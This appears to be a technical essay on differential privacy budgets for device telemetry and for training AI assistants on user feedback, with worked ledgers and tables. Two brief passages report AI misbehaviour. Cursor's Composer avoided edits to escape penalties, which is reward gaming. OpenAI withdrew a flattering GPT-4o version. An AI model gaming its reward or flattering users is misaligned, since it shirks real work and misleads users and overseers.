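In *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics*, Sun and Sun (2024) report that the discovered words made up 16.8% of the missing words people typed in English and 17.5% in Indonesian. They expect lower accuracy for languages with fewer speakers. In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) announced a newer system that processes the words in trusted hardware instead. According to InfoQ (2025), it found 3,600 missing Indonesian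 words in two days, whereas the older method had needed weeks.

### Statistics on how people use AI

Telemetry now also covers AI features. In *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025), Apple describes two methods for people who share device analytics. For Genmoji, which draws custom emoji from a written prompt, Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a certain fragment of a prompt, and they reply with noise. For email summaries, it uses invented emails:

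1. A language model writes emails on many topics. Apple converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and sends the lists to a small number of devices.
2. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and picks the closest match.
3. Apple learns which invented emails devices pick most often, but not which one any particular device picked. It can then write variations on the winners and repeat the process.

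The real emails never leave the device, but Apple gives no ε, unit of privacy or reporting period for either method, and no limit on how often it may ask the same device. It promises that a term won't become discoverable until hundreds of people use it. Converting that threshold into an ε requires knowing how many devices take part. In a yes-or-no poll, for example, 300 users stand out by three standard deviations among about 11,000 devices at ε = 1, or among half a million at ε = 4.

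*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system for statistics on generative AI, which is much easier to check from outside. As in Gboard's newest training system, phones send encrypted data to trusted hardware. Each upload, such as a transcript from Google's Recorder app, carries a policy whose settings include ε and δ. Inside the hardware, a small language model sorts the transcripts by topic, and another program counts the topics and adds noise. Google sees only the noisy counts. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) presents the system as a way to understand AI features that run on phones, but the same steps could produce statistics on chatbot conversations.

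The hardware also keeps the privacy account. The policy limits how many published results may use an upload, and the service that holds the decryption keys also records past uses. An operator who wiped the record to reset the count would also lose the keys and could no longer decrypt the data.

Cheu and colleagues also account for the choice of settings. The program limits how many topics one upload can count towards, setting the limit at the 83rd percentile of topics per upload. Suppose an attacker combines one real upload with 99 fake ones, 82 with one topic and 17 with two. Without noise, the limit would equal the number of topics in the real upload, which could reveal whether it contained an embarrassing topic. The program therefore chooses the limit privately, using a random sample of uploads that it leaves out of the final counts.

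These protections cover a single upload. A phone that uploads every day gets a new budget every day, so a weekly guarantee for each user requires that each phone upload only once a week. Cheu and colleagues plan to enable the hardware to group uploads by person and period. The example policy in their paper does not specify values for ε and δ.

| System | Published ε | What ε covers | Reporting period |
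|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome homepages | 0.53; about 2.04 in the long run | One report; all reports on one homepage | Daily |
| Windows app use | 1.672 | All apps in one period | Every six hours |
| Apple features, iOS 11 | 2 to 4 | One event | Daily, one or two events per feature |
| Gboard words, US English | 10 on the phone; 0.315 after adding up | One word | Up to 60 words in 60 days |
| Apple Intelligence | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
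| Google's AI statistics | Left open in the example policy | One upload | Set by the upload schedule |

### What published lists leave out

Khavkin and Toch, in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (2025), compared 140 deployed configurations. The median ε was 2.7 for companies and 5.8 for governments and non-profit organisations, compared with 0.1 in academic papers. They also criticise companies for disclosing too little about their parameters. For systems that keep collecting data, they converted ε to a daily value where they could, and they left one-off releases as they were. That makes sense for a chart, but it means the same ε can represent very different privacy guarantees. An ε of 2.7 per day allows a total of up to 986 in a year, compared with 2.7 for a single release.

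Of the 26 deployments with published parameters in the main part of Desfontaines' list, 13 have a guarantee that at least partly covers only a limited period, from six hours to a month, after which the budget renews. For example, Google's statistics on symptom searches have a daily ε of 1.68 per user, and its reports on people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic had a daily ε of 2.64 per user. LinkedIn lets marketers query data about its users with a total ε of 34.9 per user, month and marketer, so the budget renews each month and is multiplied by the number of marketers.

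Only one of the 13 entries includes a total over several years. LinkedIn publishes monthly reports on the skills that employers look for, with ε = 0.3 for one month of a user's skill data. But each report covers the previous five years, and Desfontaines calculates that the total ε for a user whose skills never change eventually reaches 6.

A second part of the list covers organisations that mention DP without publishing all the details. Google reported an ε "in the hundreds" for models that help people select text on Android, without saying what that ε covers. Microsoft gave ε = 4 for suggested replies in its Office programs but did not state the privacy unit. Another Microsoft post suggests that its usual ε of 4 covers each user's data over six months. If so, someone who uses the feature for five years could reach an ε of 40.

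## What would a year's account for a learning assistant contain?

An assistant's yearly account has to add up everything one user's feedback can influence, including the decisions engineers make after looking at that feedback. The total depends partly on how often people give feedback, and most people rarely do.

### How often people rate answers

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied the logs of a coding assistant used inside Google. The sample was 372 developers who had each sent it more than ten requests in nine weeks. The average developer wrote about 97 prompts, but the whole group left only about 200 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, on 0.6% of turns. The ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least two thirds of the developers rated nothing. At this rate, a user leaves about three ratings a year. About 0.1% of messages receive one of Meta's hearts,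 and at that rate the same user would leave one about every two years.

*Constraining Participation* (2024) reports the reasons surveyed ChatGPT users gave for not submitting feedback. About 35% didn't know they could, and 27% lacked the time or interest.

People express much more feedback in their next message. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of each follow-up prompt, and it found a reaction in about 8% of turns, nearly all of them negative. That would be about 45 reactions per user per year. The model's labels matched human judgments only 75% of the time, so the signal is rough. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also found mostly negative feedback in two public collections of chatbot conversations. When a model was trained on what users said they wanted, its answers improved on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.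 *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from automatically turning such remarks into preference records. A company that does this needs to account for people who never press a button.

Some users also give much more feedback than others. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a site where people compare answers from two models, collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its first nine months, an average of fewer than three each. *3D Arena* (2025), a similar site for 3D models, recorded a median of 8 votes per user and a mean of 15.2 after almost a year, with about 3.7% of users casting more than 50. People visit these sites to vote, so the counts are better evidence of this unevenness than of how often an assistant's users would rate it.

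### One user's ledger

Imagine an assistant with ten million users who write and rate as often as Google's developers. Together they leave about 31 million ratings a year. The account rests on these assumptions:

- The guarantee covers everything one user contributes in a calendar year, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Neighbouring datasets differ by the presence of one user.
- Each person has one account, and the company can link feedback to it.
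- In every calculation, the company clips each user's total contribution and adds fresh noise on its own server.
- Anyone can save every released model.
- The company releases five models a year and allows ρ = 0.25 for each, covering all uses of feedback since the last release.

The split between the lines is a choice, and another company might divide the budget differently.

| Use of feedback | ρ per release | ρ per year |
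|---|---|---|
| Training the reward model on ratings | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Updating the assistant on users' prompts | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Choosing the learning rate | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Choosing a checkpoint | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Live A/B test | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Daily dashboard | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The yearly total converts to ε ≈ 12 for someone whose data enters every line of every release, and ε ≈ 5.0 for someone who takes part in only one release. On the scale in *How to DP-fy ML*, 12 is just above the "reasonable" tier's limit of 10, which would require a total ρ of about 0.90. If the company used only public prompts to update the assistant, the second line would be zero, the total ρ would fall to 0.95, and ε would fall to about 10.3.

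The last three lines use little of the privacy budget because they release a few numbers rather than millions of weights. A private training run's ρ already covers all its checkpoints, so choosing between them uses more of the budget only for the scoring. Suppose the company scores ten checkpoints on 100,000 users whose data it held out of training, and each user adds between 0 and 1 to each checkpoint's score. With ρ = 0.01, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 22 users, or 0.02 percentage points.

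A live test needs little noise either. Han and colleagues compared versions of Meta's chatbot on a million prompts each. At the rates they report, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts and the version with a moderate weight on hearts received 1,097. If the company counted at most one heart per user, ρ = 0.01 would add noise with a standard deviation of about 7 to each count. The difference between the counts has a standard deviation of 46 from chance, and the noise would raise this to 47, so the improvement would still be statistically significant.

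Han and colleagues' work also suggests a way to run fewer live tests. Across ten versions of the chatbot, their reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. A company with a private reward model and public prompts could screen candidates this way without using more of its privacy budget. But the team also used people's data to choose what to optimise. They picked hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts were more strongly associated with users returning in their second week. A complete ledger would need to include that analysis too.

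The dashboard line covers one daily count of thumbs-down, in which each user counts at most once. The noise has a standard deviation of about 43 on a day with about 85,000 ratings. A real dashboard would have many more graphs, and each graph that includes the same rating would need a share of the 0.02.

The account should include graphs that only employees see, because employees act on them and the results of their decisions reach the public. Jackson and colleagues describe how Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers saw in their monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and they changed the reward. If engineers make such a change after looking at exact figures, nobody can calculate its ρ, and the account no longer has a valid total. If they look only at noisy figures, the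 decision is post-processing.

### What tuning costs

Tuning is the item companies are most likely to leave out of the account. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) describes its privacy loss as "often totally ignored". Even a single number such as the learning rate can reveal a little about the data, as Papernot and Steinke (2021) show in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*. They trained a simple classifier on 40 invented data points and looked for the best value of one setting. Adding eight unusual points changed which value worked best, so someone who saw only the chosen value could infer whether those points were in the data. The privacy guarantee is therefore incomplete if a company protects privacy when training the final model but not when tuning it.

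The ledger's third line adds up the ρ of five trial runs, which is the simplest approach. Each run gets 0.006, which makes it about 4.5 times as noisy as the final reward-model run. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) similarly reserves half of its budget for choosing the learning rate, but measures the budget in μ, which for Gaussian noise equals √(2ρ). Half of μ is a quarter of ρ, so the final run needs only about 15% more noise than it would without tuning.

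When the number of runs is fixed, releasing only the best one can cause as much privacy loss as releasing them all. Suppose a run fails 10% of the time if a certain person's data is included and 5% of the time if it isn't, so a failure is twice as likely with the data as without it. If the company makes ten runs and even the best one is a failure, all ten must have failed, which is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely with the person's data as without it.

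Making the number of runs random solves most of this problem. If the company has a 10% chance of stopping after each run, it still makes ten runs on average, but a bad final result probably means it stopped early. That result is only about 2.1 times as likely with the person's data as without it. Liu and Talwar proved in *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (2018) that releasing the best of a random number of runs has a privacy loss of at most 3ε when each run satisfies ε-DP with δ = 0. Papernot and Steinke reduced this bound to 2ε by using a different distribution for the number of runs, and extended the result to the kind of accounting used for noisy gradients.

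Their formula shows how tuning would change the yearly ε if each release consisted of one training run with ρ = 0.25. The table assumes the company scores the candidates on people whose data it didn't train on.

| How the company picks its settings | Yearly ε, tuning at one release | Yearly ε, tuning at all five |
|---|---|---|
| Public data or default settings | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Best of a random number of runs, ten on average | 14.2 | 22.6 |
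| Exactly ten runs, adding up ρ | 21.5 | 46.4 |

Because the number of runs is random, the company may have to accept the result of a single run with a randomly chosen setting. With the distribution used in the table, the chance of this is 27%. Repeating the procedure until the number is convenient would break the guarantee.

A much better general rule is unlikely. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* constructs a case in which the true privacy loss is almost as high as the existing bound. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) improves the accounting, but notes that the leading methods still have a significant overhead. For an assistant, it is sensible to tune rarely, and on public data where possible. In their latest Gboard experiments, Daly and colleagues tested only one configuration per model.

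### Why rollback and deletion refund nothing

A withdrawn model's 0.25 stays in the ledger, because people may have saved its answers. A rollback can even add to the total. Restoring the old weights adds nothing, because they were already public, but the decision to withdraw a model reveals a little about the feedback behind it. OpenAI, for example, watched early usage and user feedback for two days before it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o. Such a decision must be counted separately unless it relied on figures that were already private.

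Unlike restoring the old version, retraining it on the same feedback with fresh noise doubles ρ from 0.25 to 0.5, because anyone with both versions can average them and remove some of the noise. Daly and colleagues' system blocks this automatically. In their example, a training program publishes a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. The program may restart from a state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because it would then publish the round 200 model a second time with different noise.

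Deleting data prevents future privacy loss but doesn't undo past loss. Someone who takes part in the first two releases and then deletes all their feedback stays at ρ = 0.5, or ε ≈ 7.3, instead of rising to ρ = 1.25. If the company deletes its record of that 0.5 along with the feedback and the person comes back in the same year, their recorded total restarts at zero and their true total can exceed the limit. The company can prevent this by keeping the number without the conversations, or by excluding the person from training until January.

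### A new version every five hours

The same yearly ρ of 1.25 can also cover 1,752 versions, if each update uses one noisy sum of clipped contributions. With independent noise, someone who takes part in m updates has a total ρ of m/(2z²), so the noise multiplier has to be

$$z=\sqrt{\frac{m}{2.5}}.$$

If a user can enter every update, z is about 26.5. If the company limits each user to ten updates a year, z is 2. Both values assume that training uses the whole privacy budget, leaving nothing for tuning, tests or dashboards. If training gets only the 0.90 allotted in the ledger, the values rise to about 31 and 2.4. If the company also kept each person's updates far apart, correlated noise could further lower the noise in the released models.

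The next table shows the noise in the average gradient, assuming that each rating in an update comes from a different user and that the cap removes few ratings. C is the clipping cap.

| Rating rate | Ratings per update | Noise in the average, no cap | Noise in the average, at most ten updates per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (Google's coding assistant) | 17,700 | 0.0015 C | 0.00011 C |
| 0.1% (Meta's hearts) | 3,200 | 0.0083 C | 0.00063 C |

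A rough yardstick is the noise in Gboard's runs, which is about 0.0011 C with 6,500 phones and a noise multiplier of 7. With the cap, even feedback at the rate of Meta's hearts provides enough data to keep the noise below that level. Without the cap, the updates would be almost eight times as noisy as Gboard's. This comparison is reasonable only for a small reward model, and even then one rating provides less to learn from than the typing stored on a phone.

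The cap will remove some ratings, but it also reduces z to 7.5% of its former value, so the average gradient becomes less noisy as long as more than 7.5% of the feedback remains. Judging by the published distribution, a limit of ten votes per person on 3D Arena would have kept between 35% and 59% of the votes. The cap helps there because a few people vote much more than everyone else, and without it the company would have to add enough noise to protect the heaviest voter.

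The same cap would work badly for a coding assistant that learns from every session. Someone who uses it 230 days a year, in two five-hour windows each day, contributes to 460 updates. If all users did this, z would be about 13.6 without a cap. A cap of ten updates would cut z to 2 but discard 98% of the data, making the average gradient almost seven times noisier. The company would do better to release updates less often.

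### Losing the heaviest raters

People who rate often don't always give the most useful feedback. *Evaluating the Application of Large Language Models to Generate Feedback* (2024) describes a programming tutor that required students to rate its comments. Four students who each gave more than 100 ratings almost always chose the top score, because that was the quickest way to continue. Excluding them lowered the average rating from 5.54 to 5.05 on a seven-point scale. A cap on each person's influence would have made their ratings skew the average much less.

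In other cases, a cap would remove feedback that the company needs. In Nam and colleagues' data, conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones, so people with difficult problems may give more feedback than people whose first answer was fine, and would reach a cap sooner. Hearts have the opposite bias. Han and colleagues found them mostly in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so capping the heaviest users of hearts might make the data more representative.

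The company can keep the extra ratings by collecting each person's ratings and using them together in ten updates spread over the year, clipping the total as usual. Every rating then has some influence, and z stays at 2. But some feedback would be more than a month old by the time the model learned from it. That may be acceptable for a reward model, but it doesn't suit a method like Composer's, which needs reactions to the current version.

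### What providers have published

As of 5 December 2026, no provider of a general-purpose assistant appears to have published a formal privacy guarantee for training on its users' feedback. OpenAI and Cursor mention none in their posts, and Han and colleagues say only that Meta analysed user interactions in de-identified form under its terms of service. A company may add noise without announcing it, but users can't check or rely on an unstated guarantee.

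Providers let users control whether a chat enters training and how long it is kept. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, compared ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity in September. Training on chats was on by default at three of the five, and paying for a personal plan didn't change the setting. All five offered temporary chats that stay out of training, though ChatGPT, Claude and Grok could keep them for up to 30 days and Gemini for 72 hours. These settings help the people who use them, but they don't limit what a model can reveal about people whose chats it learns from.

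Google has come closest with the externally verifiable Gboard system that Daly and colleagues announced in October 2026. The team has begun exploring other uses, such as generating synthetic data, but has not announced a version for feedback on Gemini.
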